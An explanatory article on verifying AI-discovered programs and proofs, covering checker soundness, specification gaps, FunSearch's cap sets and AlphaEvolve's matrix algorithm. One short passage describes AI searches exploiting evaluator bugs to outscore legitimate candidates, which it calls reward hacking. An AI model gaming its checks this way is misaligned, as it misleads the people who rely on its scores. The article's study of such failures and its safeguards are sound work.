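# Checking what AI systems discover: automatic verification of programs and proofs, and its limits

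## Checking a product instead of trusting the system that made it

Automatic verification uses a computer program to decide whether a finished product meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers and software engineers have relied on it for decades, and some mathematicians use it to check proofs. It now has a new role, because AI systems search for programs, mathematical objects and proofs that their builders did not predict. A short program that people can read in full can sometimes determine whether such a result is right, even though nobody fully understands how a large neural network arrives at it.

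People can check an AI system's result without trusting the system because the result is an *artifact*, a finished product that can be inspected apart from its maker. An *evaluator* is a fixed program that runs or inspects a candidate artifact and returns a score or a verdict. It needs no access to the neural network that produced the candidate. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes this arrangement as an untrusted finder paired with a small trusted checker. The checker rejects any candidate that the finder got wrong. The paper explains researchers' heavy reliance on this arrangement by pointing to OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant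 in which people write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A completed sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Filling in the grid may take many false starts, but anyone can check a solution by inspecting those 27 groups and comparing the grid with the printed clues. The check is the same whether the solver used logic, guessed or copied the answer.

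Logic puzzles of the following kind show the same gap more sharply:

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c)\land(\lnot a \lor c \lor d)\land(\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d)$$

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The task is to make each letter true or false so that the whole formula is true. Setting *a*, *c* and *d* to true and *b* to false works because every bracket then contains at least one true entry, which can be checked in one pass along the formula. Such a choice of values is called a *satisfying assignment*. With four letters there are only 16 combinations, so trial and error would be enough. With 300 letters there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try, but a computer can still check any one of them in a fraction of a second.

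There are cleverer methods than trying every combination, and they have recently improved. The exponential-time hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the work needed to solve formulas with three entries per bracket (the problem 3-SAT) grows exponentially with the number of letters. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The proof implies that finding a solution to this problem is less hard than many theorists had assumed, though nobody has a method whose running time stays below a fixed power of the formula's length.

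Complexity theorists say a computer does something "quickly" if the time it takes stays within that threshold, a fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short *certificate* that a computer can check quickly. A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it, such as the filled grid for "this sudoku has a solution" or the list of values for "some assignment makes this formula true". In symbols, the answer to *x* is yes exactly when there is a *w*, not much longer than *x*, for which a fast test *R*(*x*, *w*) succeeds. The class *P* consists of the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class is still open. In practice people assume that finding is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking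 for problems in NP, but nobody has proved it.

The definition of NP is lopsided, since only a "yes" has to come with a certificate. In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) study the same asymmetry in AI systems that guess and check, on questions where the search has no limit. "This sentence has a proof" has the form ∃*w* *R*(*a*, *w*), which means that some candidate passes the test, so one checked proof is enough to establish it. An exploit is an input or program that makes a system do something it must never do. "This program has no exploit" has the form ∀*w* ¬*R*(*a*, *w*), which means that every candidate fails. Each failed attack rules out one candidate and leaves infinitely many. Kang and Kim then consider a loop that combines any computable guesser, limited to a finite budget of guesses, with a reliable checker. They prove that every "yes" from this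 loop is correct, but that if the underlying question is undecidable, the loop will wrongly answer "no" on infinitely many problems that do have a solution. A better model finds more solutions within its budget, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that none exists. Only a proof covering all candidates can establish that no exploit exists, and such a proof is itself a finite object that a computer can check.

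For many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives two examples: adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and anyone can propose a diet in a sentence that would take years to test. Researchers dispute whether checking is easier than finding in general, but it is easier in searches for mathematical objects. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, by Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes such a search using evolutionary program search, a loop in which a language model rewrites the best programs found so far and an evaluator decides which to keep. A human-written function enforces the mathematical rules, and the model's programs only determine which options are tried first.

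### Three questions about a passed check

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Only a sound checker can guarantee a result from an untrusted finder. Soundness depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable, including the checker's code, the compiler that translates it and the hardware that runs it. A sudoku checker's own code fits on a page. Proof assistants are far larger, so their designers leave the final check to a small proof kernel. Soundness is especially hard to maintain against an AI search because it may submit thousands of candidates, and one that exploits a bug in the evaluator can outscore every legitimate candidate. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

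*Does the specification match what people meant?* The specification is the precise statement of what an artifact must do or prove, and *correctness* means only that the artifact meets it. A sudoku checker whose author forgot the printed clues would accept any valid grid and still be sound for its specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list-sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

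Amster and colleagues also measured how well language models catch such gaps. Part of their benchmark uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and includes 182 cases in which the English description and the formal specification disagree. Dafny's verifier passed all 182. The researchers had picked cases that would pass, so this result proves that the blind spot exists but doesn't measure how common it is. A language model given both texts side by side scored 84.0 out of 100 on the Dafny cases, averaging its success on matching and mismatched pairs. The score rose to 93.1 when one model first translated the specification into plain English without seeing the description, and a second model compared the two English texts. Separating the steps helps because a reader who already knows the request tends to see it in the specification. Even so, the result is still a model's judgment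 about what two texts mean, with a known error rate.

When the same AI system writes both a program and its tests, one misreading of the request produces a wrong program and a test that accepts it, as *FCP* (2026) points out. Someone other than the system has to say what the request meant. *Intent Formalization* (2026) states that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

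*Is using the artifact safe?* An artifact is safe to use if using it causes no unacceptable harm. This is broader than the absence of exploits, which Kang and Kim analyse, because it depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued this in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. The navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which exploded and destroyed a satellite. Similarly, a gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. Leveson had examined hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The requirements were always at fault. Her sample comes from industries that test their code heavily,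 so coding errors may be rare there because testing catches them. It is still strong evidence that a program can cause deaths even when it meets its specification.

Software engineers have older terms for part of this, *verification* and *validation*. Barry Boehm gave the standard definitions in 1984, and UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) shorten them to "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. According to *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, verification compares a product with its written requirements, and validation compares it with what customers and other interested parties expect. Validation is done in the environment where they will use the product, preferably with the real operators. Products sometimes pass verification but fail validation.

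Verification checks whether a product is correct, meaning that it meets its specification. Whether to trust the verification tool depends on whether the tool is sound. Validation checks whether the specification matches what people meant. Safety in use overlaps with validation but is not the same. A product can satisfy everyone who ordered it and still injure someone who did not, and people may later use it in an environment that nobody considered during validation.

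*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme that aims to make safety in use checkable. It combines a verifier and a safety specification with a *world model*, a description of what would happen in the world as a result of an AI system's output. The verifier calculates how far the system satisfies the specification within that model. The guarantee inherits every error in the world model, and Leveson holds that complete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. The proposal grades world models by quality, so it does not assume a perfect one. How incomplete a model can be before the guarantee loses its value remains unsettled.

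### How much different checks establish

Passing some kinds of check establishes correctness much more firmly than passing others. The table lists five kinds, from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact finite check | This object has the stated property; the program examined every case without rounding | Bugs in a short checking program |
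| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms, even if it covers infinitely many cases | Bugs in a larger trusted base |
| Tests on sampled inputs | The artifact behaved properly on the inputs tried | Every other input |
| Simulation | The artifact behaved properly inside a model | Whether the model matches reality |
| Measurement after deployment | The artifact has behaved acceptably so far, where people used it | Rare events, new conditions and other causes of the same result |

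Finite checks and formal proofs rank close together at the top, and Eigner and colleagues allow the word "proved" for both a general proof and an exact certificate. A finite check comes first here because a competent programmer can rewrite a sudoku checker in an afternoon and compare results, while very few people could rebuild a proof assistant. Formal proof can establish far more, since no finite list of cases can prove a theorem about all whole numbers. A finite check must also be exact to count as proof, because computers normally round decimal numbers and a check that ignores the rounding gives only numerical evidence. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) therefore calls for exact fractions, or for arithmetic that keeps each value between a lower and an upper bound and always rounds those bounds outward.

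Testing gives much weaker assurance than proof. Leveson cites an estimate that an aircraft collision-avoidance system had 10⁴⁰ possible states; at a billion tests a second, checking them all would take roughly 10²³ years. Random testing can still put a statistical limit on the failure rate. If 10,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use all pass, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on such inputs is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit does not apply if an adversary picks the inputs or if ordinary use changes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for profiling language models, attaches an evidence level to every verdict because "accepted" had covered evidence of very different strength.

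Simulation ranks lower because it adds a model of the surroundings that may be wrong. Leveson notes that developers ran self-driving cars through billions of simulated cases, and the cars still had accidents on real roads. Measurement after deployment doesn't need this model, but it covers only the situations that happened to arise, and any harm occurs before the results are known.

The order looks quite different for safety in use. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) ranks evidence about real-world behaviour separately, with long-term monitoring in operation at the top and standard benchmarks near the bottom. An exact check of a scheduling program's arithmetic cannot show what happens when a data centre runs it during a power failure. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests a practice that fits both rankings, which is to publish each result with both the claim that the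 evidence supports and the stronger claim that it does not support.

### Wei's list of what makes a task easy to check

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Wei proposed that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this "verifier's law" and names five properties that matter.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
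2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond right and wrong.

Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, a problem tackled by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses evolutionary program search. Every proposed packing has a size, so the system can detect even slight improvements and build on them. The method need not work on any other problem, because the packing itself is the goal. Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a similar list, saying that a task must allow fresh starts, many attempts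 and an automatic reward.

"Law" is a strong word for Wei's proposal. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, nearly all of which have the first four properties. He adds that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison and cannot show that progress is *proportional* to verifiability. The proposal is more convincing as an explanation of where search has an advantage, because fast, graded feedback lets a system learn from very many attempts.

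Verifiability also depends partly on human work. Wei observes that an answer key makes a mathematics contest trivial to mark, and that thorough test cases make a programming exercise similarly easy to check. Somebody has to write the key or the tests beforehand, and any mistake in them becomes part of the evaluator. His low-noise condition therefore requires both a sound checker and a good specification. None of his conditions concerns harm, so a program that breaks into a server can fit them well. Everyone can agree on whether the program got in, and a test may take seconds.

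## FunSearch and large cap sets

Evolutionary program search in its current form began with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023 in a blog post, *FunSearch* by Fawzi and Romera Paredes. Its best-known result is a set of 512 points that broke a record in a long-studied mathematical problem, and a few lines of code can check that set completely.

### Checking a cap set

The cap set problem concerns a grid of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Addition wraps around after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. The grid has nine points in two dimensions and 3⁸ = 6,561 in eight. Three different points *x*, *y* and *z* lie on a line exactly when *x* + *y* + *z* = 0 in every coordinate. A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find how large such a set can be in each dimension.

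Two points determine the third point on their line, because *z* must equal −(*x* + *y*). To check a candidate set, take each pair, work out the third point and make sure that the set does not contain it. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form six pairs:

| Pair | Sum | Third point on the line |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,2) |
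| (0,1) and (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (2,1) | (1,2) |

Each pair's third point contains a 2 and none of the original four points does, so the four points form a cap set. The same argument works in any dimension. Two different points made only of 0s and 1s differ in some coordinate, and their third point has a 2 in that coordinate. The points without a 2 therefore form a cap set, which has 2⁸ = 256 points in dimension 8.

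FunSearch's set in dimension 8 is twice that size, with 512 points. These form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and each pair determines a third point that must not be in the set. A laptop can check all of these third points in well under a second, using only whole numbers. The previous record was 496 points, according to *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024).

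Passing this check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that 512 is the maximum, which would require ruling out every larger set. Ellenberg and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10⁷⁶⁰ combinations in dimension 8. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, November 2026) still listed 512 as the best result for dimension 8.

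### How the search works

In FunSearch, a person writes a fixed program, the *skeleton*, and the language model writes one replaceable part of it rather than listing points directly. For cap sets, that part is a function called *priority*, which gives each point in the grid a number. The skeleton sorts the points by that number and goes down the list, adding each point unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. An evaluator then counts the points in the finished set to get the score.

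The search starts from a trivial priority function and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks two high-scoring priority functions from its database.
2. It shows them to the language model as successive versions and asks for the next version.
3. The skeleton builds a cap set with the new function, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The new function enters the database with its score, unless it failed to run.

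The original system repeated this loop millions of times and split the database into "islands" that evolved separately. In the version Ellenberg and colleagues describe, the system regularly clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the other islands. This keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.

Suppose a simple priority function puts all the points without a 2 first. The skeleton accepts all 256 of them and then rejects every other point, because each one completes a line with two of those already chosen. To reach 512, the model has to write a priority function that orders the points better.

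The skeleton also makes the search hard to cheat. Omar Fawzi (2026), in his slides *FunSearch*, points out that it guarantees a cap set whatever the priority function does. A poor function still produces a valid cap set, but a small one. The pair check on the finished list removes the need to trust even the skeleton. The evolved functions are still untrusted code, so Ellenberg and colleagues scan each one for dangerous operations before running it and support running it in isolation.

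### What people learned from the programs

A list of 512 points would have been enough to set the record, but a program can also give mathematicians a method to study. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on FunSearch, told DeepMind of its programs: "When I study them, I learn something".

His clearest example is how fast cap sets grow with dimension. The growth rate is the number by which the largest size is multiplied, on average, for each added dimension. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set, so the 512-point set in dimension 8 yields one of 512² points in dimension 16. Repeating this gives a growth rate of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Better rates come from *admissible sets*, finite collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. Fred Tyrrell had used them to reach 2.2180 in *New Lower Bounds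 for Cap Sets* (2022), the first improvement in nearly two decades.

FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the rate to 2.2184. Ellenberg read the winning code and noticed that it relied on a symmetry nobody had recognised in the problem. The team restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and the rate rose to 2.2202. Davis, who is sceptical of most of the project, calls this exchange its most interesting aspect and adds that it depended on output a person could read.

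*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) observes that this result also rests on finding a single finite object. A computer can check that object, the admissible set, but extending the result to every large dimension relies on a theorem that people proved. Anyone relying on the growth rate has to trust that theorem as well as the checking program.

In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) has since set a new record by using a different construction and exact integer comparisons to prove that the growth rate exceeds 2.2292. The best upper bound is about 2.755. In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved that multiplying copies of any one cap set always gives a growth rate below the true one. Their method for improving on a given set would have changed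 the record at the time only in the 452nd decimal place.

The 512-point set also fits a general pattern. Holden built a cap set of 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the previous best was 1,082. Its three layers have 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers are FunSearch's set after a change of coordinates. Holden proved that the construction works and also ran the exact pair check. He started from a 236-point cap set published in 1994, not from FunSearch's code. His result is therefore good evidence that people can now explain the 512-point set, but weaker evidence that they got the explanation from the program.

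Unlike lists, programs can also run at sizes they were not evolved for. Ellenberg and colleagues tried this on a different problem, choosing points in a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A function evolved on a 9 × 9 grid also beat random ordering on much larger grids. It gave high priority to points near the edge, a tactic the researchers found obvious afterwards but had not thought of.

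### Bin packing: legal packings, uncertain heuristics

DeepMind also applied FunSearch to *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule of thumb, or *heuristic*, is best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch evolved new functions for ranking the bins.

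A single packing is easy to check by adding up the sizes in each bin and comparing each total with the capacity. But FunSearch's output here is the heuristic, and its value depends on items that have not yet arrived. Its average score on sample problems is evidence of that value but doesn't prove it.

The gains were large on problems like those samples. Davis reproduces results for item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. With 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than the optimum, and FunSearch's heuristic used 0.68% more. With 100,000 items, the figures were 3.79% and 0.03%.

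Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten bin-packing heuristics on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. They confirmed FunSearch's gains on the kinds of problem used in the search, but best fit came first overall. One FunSearch heuristic came second. The one evolved on Weibull data came last on every collection, including one that also used a Weibull distribution. Its packings could all have been valid, but its average excess was almost 20 times that of best fit.

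These heuristics also test whether a readable program is an understandable one. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed two of them in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. The simpler one is a list of if-then rules for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. In effect, it places an item in a bin that would have at most 7 units left or, failing that, in one that would have more than 21. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a smaller gap can never be filled. The approach helps only when many items arrive; with fewer than 90, best fit did better.

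The heuristic for Weibull data was much harder to explain. One line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez, who are scheduling specialists, worked out what the code does only by treating it as a black box and running experiments on it. It behaves roughly as if it had a threshold of 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They then wrote a simple rule with two adjustable numbers that slightly outperformed both heuristics and took minutes to tune on a laptop. They concede that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

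Fawzi and Romera Paredes suggested that companies could use such heuristics in industrial systems, for example to allocate computing jobs in data centres. A company that does this needs to know which workload the heuristic was evolved on and watch for changes in workload, because the legality check will keep passing after the heuristic has become a bad choice.

### How much did FunSearch achieve?

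In 2025, Ellenberg and colleagues published a new implementation of FunSearch that mathematicians can run cheaply. They tested seven language models on the cap set problem in dimension 8, with eight runs per model at about $0.50 to $20 a run. The largest set they found had 448 points, fewer than FunSearch's original 512 and the earlier record of 496. The average result for each model was between 348 and 390. The program that produced the 512-point record may have been in some models' training data, but none of the models reproduced its result.

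Spending more did not help much. The most expensive model averaged 388, and one of the cheapest averaged 390. Two runs with 50 times the usual budget reached only 370 and 349, while the best of eight short runs with the same model reached 379. The researchers suggest that a long run may get stuck because of early choices, and recommend many short runs instead.

These budgets were far smaller than DeepMind's, so the results do not cast doubt on the original discovery, which the pair check confirms in any case. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) matched the original result of 512 with a method that needs up to a hundred times fewer calls to the language model. Their model writes programs with adjustable parts, and an ordinary search algorithm tries out the combinations. They also gave the model a hint about symmetry, which they say helped greatly.

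Davis accepted the 512-point set but thought the excitement about it was unwarranted. He argued that FunSearch's contribution to mathematics was not clearly greater than that of earlier AI systems, and that the method suits only a narrow class of problems. He was especially unimpressed by the language model's role, and thought its success showed almost nothing about mathematical understanding. The prompts did not identify the problem. They gave the model two functions, and it had to write a similar third one, millions of times. Davis gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry insight.

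He is right about understanding, but the correctness of the result did not depend on it. Evidence he reports himself also shows that the model was more useful than his description suggests. In a test on admissible sets, DeepMind replaced the language model with hand-written rules for altering programs. That version needed more than a million attempts to come within 800 points of the best possible score. FunSearch's best run was 468 points short after 840 calls to the model, and it reached the optimum after about 1.7 million.

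Davis also judged the technique one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. That forecast now looks wrong. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve code in any programming language. By June 2026, according to Omar Fawzi, AlphaEvolve had helped advance hundreds of mathematical problems.

His question about selection is harder to answer. DeepMind reported results on four mathematical problems, and Davis pointed out that its paper does not list which others the team tried. An exact check proves that a published success is real, but it does not show how many searches failed. The 56 short runs by Ellenberg and colleagues, none of which got past 448, are a rare public record of how often this kind of search fails.

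## AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Its best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that the standard fast method needs. A short program can check this algorithm as completely as the pair check verifies a cap set. The check does not show whether the algorithm is new, stays accurate on a real computer or saves any time.

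### What AlphaEvolve adds to FunSearch

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Scoring one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
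| Language models | Small; larger ones did not help | Stronger models give better results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the drop from millions of candidates to thousands remarkable. He doubted the entry on languages because he found no experiment outside Python. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), does mention one, a change to a chip design in the hardware language Verilog.

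AlphaEvolve used two Google models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the candidate programs, while Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. Evaluation can run in stages, so that a candidate reaches the tests that are harder and take more computation only if it does well on the easy ones. Scoring programs on several measures helps even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which do well on different measures give the model more varied examples to learn from.

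The user writes the evaluator, a function called *evaluate*, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The evaluator stays outside those blocks, so the system can change how it searches but not how the user scores the results. A later and larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), describes the same setup. Users can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. The correctness of the matrix algorithm does not depend on those grades, which are opinions.

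### Multiplication algorithms as sums of simple terms

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* uses eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer *C*. For example, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out his products as follows:

| Product | Where it goes in the answer |
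|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | added to c₁₁ and c₂₂ |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | added to c₂₁, subtracted from c₂₂ |
| p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | added to c₁₂ and c₂₂ |
| p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | added to c₁₁ and c₂₁ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | added to c₁₂, subtracted from c₁₁ |
| p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | added to c₂₂ |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | added to c₁₁ |

To get c₁₂, add p₃ and p₅. The two terms in a₁₁b₂₂ cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required.

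Three lists of numbers describe each product completely. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists for p₃ are (1, 0, 0, 0) for *A*, (0, 1, 0, −1) for *B* and (0, 1, 0, 1) for *C*. Matrix multiplication itself can also be described by numbers, in a three-dimensional array called the matrix multiplication *tensor*. The array has one position for every choice of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of *C*. A position holds 1 if the product of its *A* and *B* entries is a term in the sum for its *C* entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions, eight of which hold a 1.

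Each of Strassen's products fills an array of the same shape, where the number at each position is the product of the three matching numbers from its lists. Such an array is a *rank-one term*. An algorithm with *r* multiplications is correct exactly when its *r* rank-one terms add up to the tensor *T* at every position:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{r} u_t(i)\,v_t(j)\,w_t(k) = T(i,j,k)$$

Here *u*, *v* and *w* are the three lists for product number *t*. The smallest possible *r*, called the *rank* of the tensor, is hard to find. Novikov and colleagues note that nobody knows it even for 3×3 matrices.

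Strassen's method also works when the entries are matrices, because every product keeps the part from *A* on the left and the part from *B* on the right. A 4×4 matrix can be divided into a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block multiplications. Each block multiplication takes seven ordinary multiplications by the same method, for a total of 49.

### Checking 4,096 coefficients

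A 4×4 matrix has 16 entries, so the tensor for multiplying two such matrices has 16³ = 4,096 positions. Of these, 64 must hold 1 and the other 4,032 must hold 0. These conditions are the *Brent equations*; *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) counts 729 of them for the 3×3 case. To check a 48-term algorithm, a program adds up 48 numbers at each position and compares the total with the tensor, which takes fewer than 200,000 small calculations.

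If every coefficient matches, this finite check proves that the formula gives the right answer whatever numbers the matrices contain.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 terms by evolving a program that searches for them by gradient descent, a method that starts from random numbers and adjusts them little by little to reduce a measure of error called the *loss*. DeepMind supplied a standard version of this program, and AlphaEvolve improved it through 15 successive changes. Some of the changes added random noise, and others rewrote the loss. Rewriting the loss was harmless because the loss only guides the search. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest terms it reached for each matrix size and by the share of random starts that reached that number.

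Gradient descent produces numbers such as 0.4998, which leave a small error at many positions. Accepting small errors would be a mistake, because some tensors can be approximated as closely as one likes with fewer terms than an exact solution needs. The same thing happens with sums of cubes:

$$\frac{(x+\varepsilon y)^3 - x^3}{3\varepsilon} = x^2y + \varepsilon xy^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}y^3$$

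As ε shrinks, the two cubes on the left come arbitrarily close to *x*²*y* but never equal it. An exact formula needs three cubes. Similarly, a checker that tolerated small errors could accept an algorithm that uses too few multiplications and always gives slightly wrong answers.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator therefore rounds every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking. Computers store these numbers exactly, so the evaluator can require the totals to match the tensor exactly. The researchers also asked for such numbers in the prompt, and the evolved loss penalises entries far from them. Rounding can make a correct solution fail, for instance if it uses thirds, but it cannot make a wrong one pass.

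A checker can be just as strict while accepting more kinds of number. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the open problem of finding a 47-term algorithm. Its checker accepts any exact fraction, as well as numbers such as √2 if the solver gives an equation that defines them. It rejects all decimals, even 0.5.

AlphaEvolve reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. The number fell from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, and from 93 to 90 for 4×5 times 5×6. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the records of 23 and 93. DeepMind published the algorithms with Python code to check them. Within a week of the announcement, Xu was trying to prove the 48-term formula correct in Lean (*AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*, 2025).

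### Removing the complex numbers

The 48-term algorithm uses *complex numbers*, which combine ordinary numbers with *i*, the square root of −1. It also works on ordinary matrices, but the intermediate products may be complex, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculated that the algorithm therefore needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for ordinary matrices, which could eliminate the saving.

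This objection was sound when Davis raised it in early June 2025, but mathematicians answered it the same month. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one that uses only fractions. They relied on a fact about matrices: for any invertible *X*, *Y* and *Z*,

$$(XAY^{-1})(YBZ^{-1}) = X(AB)Z^{-1}$$

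Changing coordinates in this way turns one 48-term algorithm into another, and the right change removes every *i*. The three researchers found it using the algorithm's symmetries. These generate all 48 terms from two, so the researchers needed a change that left only real numbers in those two terms and four symmetries.

Moran and colleagues later replaced this partly hand-guided search with a general procedure that either finds a suitable change of coordinates or proves that none exists. They also proved that no such change turns AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one with only whole-number coefficients. The version with fractions requires dividing by 2, so it fails in arithmetic where 2 equals 0. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found an algorithm with 47 multiplications for that arithmetic.

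### Was it the first?

Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve's evaluator did not test that claim, because it scores algorithms by counting their terms, whether or not they are new.

The words "in this setting" matter, because a method with 48 multiplications has existed since 1968. It comes from Shmuel Winograd and uses the identity

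$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

Each of the 16 entries of a 4×4 product is the sum of two such pairs of terms, so the entries need 32 multiplications of the first kind. The products a₁a₂ depend only on a row of *A*, and the products b₁b₂ only on a column of *B*, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. This adds 8 multiplications for *A* and 8 for *B*, for a total of 48.

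Winograd's identity holds only if the entries *commute*, meaning that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. Ordinary numbers commute but matrices generally do not, so the method fails when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but exclude them because they do not decompose the tensor and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. This restriction is reasonable because recursion is the main reason to want a fast 4×4 method, but the claim of 48 multiplications instead of 49 is misleading unless the restriction is stated.

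Igor Kaporin's algorithm is a more serious challenge to the claim. Moran and colleagues credit him with a 48-multiplication algorithm over the complex numbers that does decompose the tensor. His article appeared in a mathematics journal in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement. Epoch AI still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such algorithm, but on this evidence Kaporin published one earlier.

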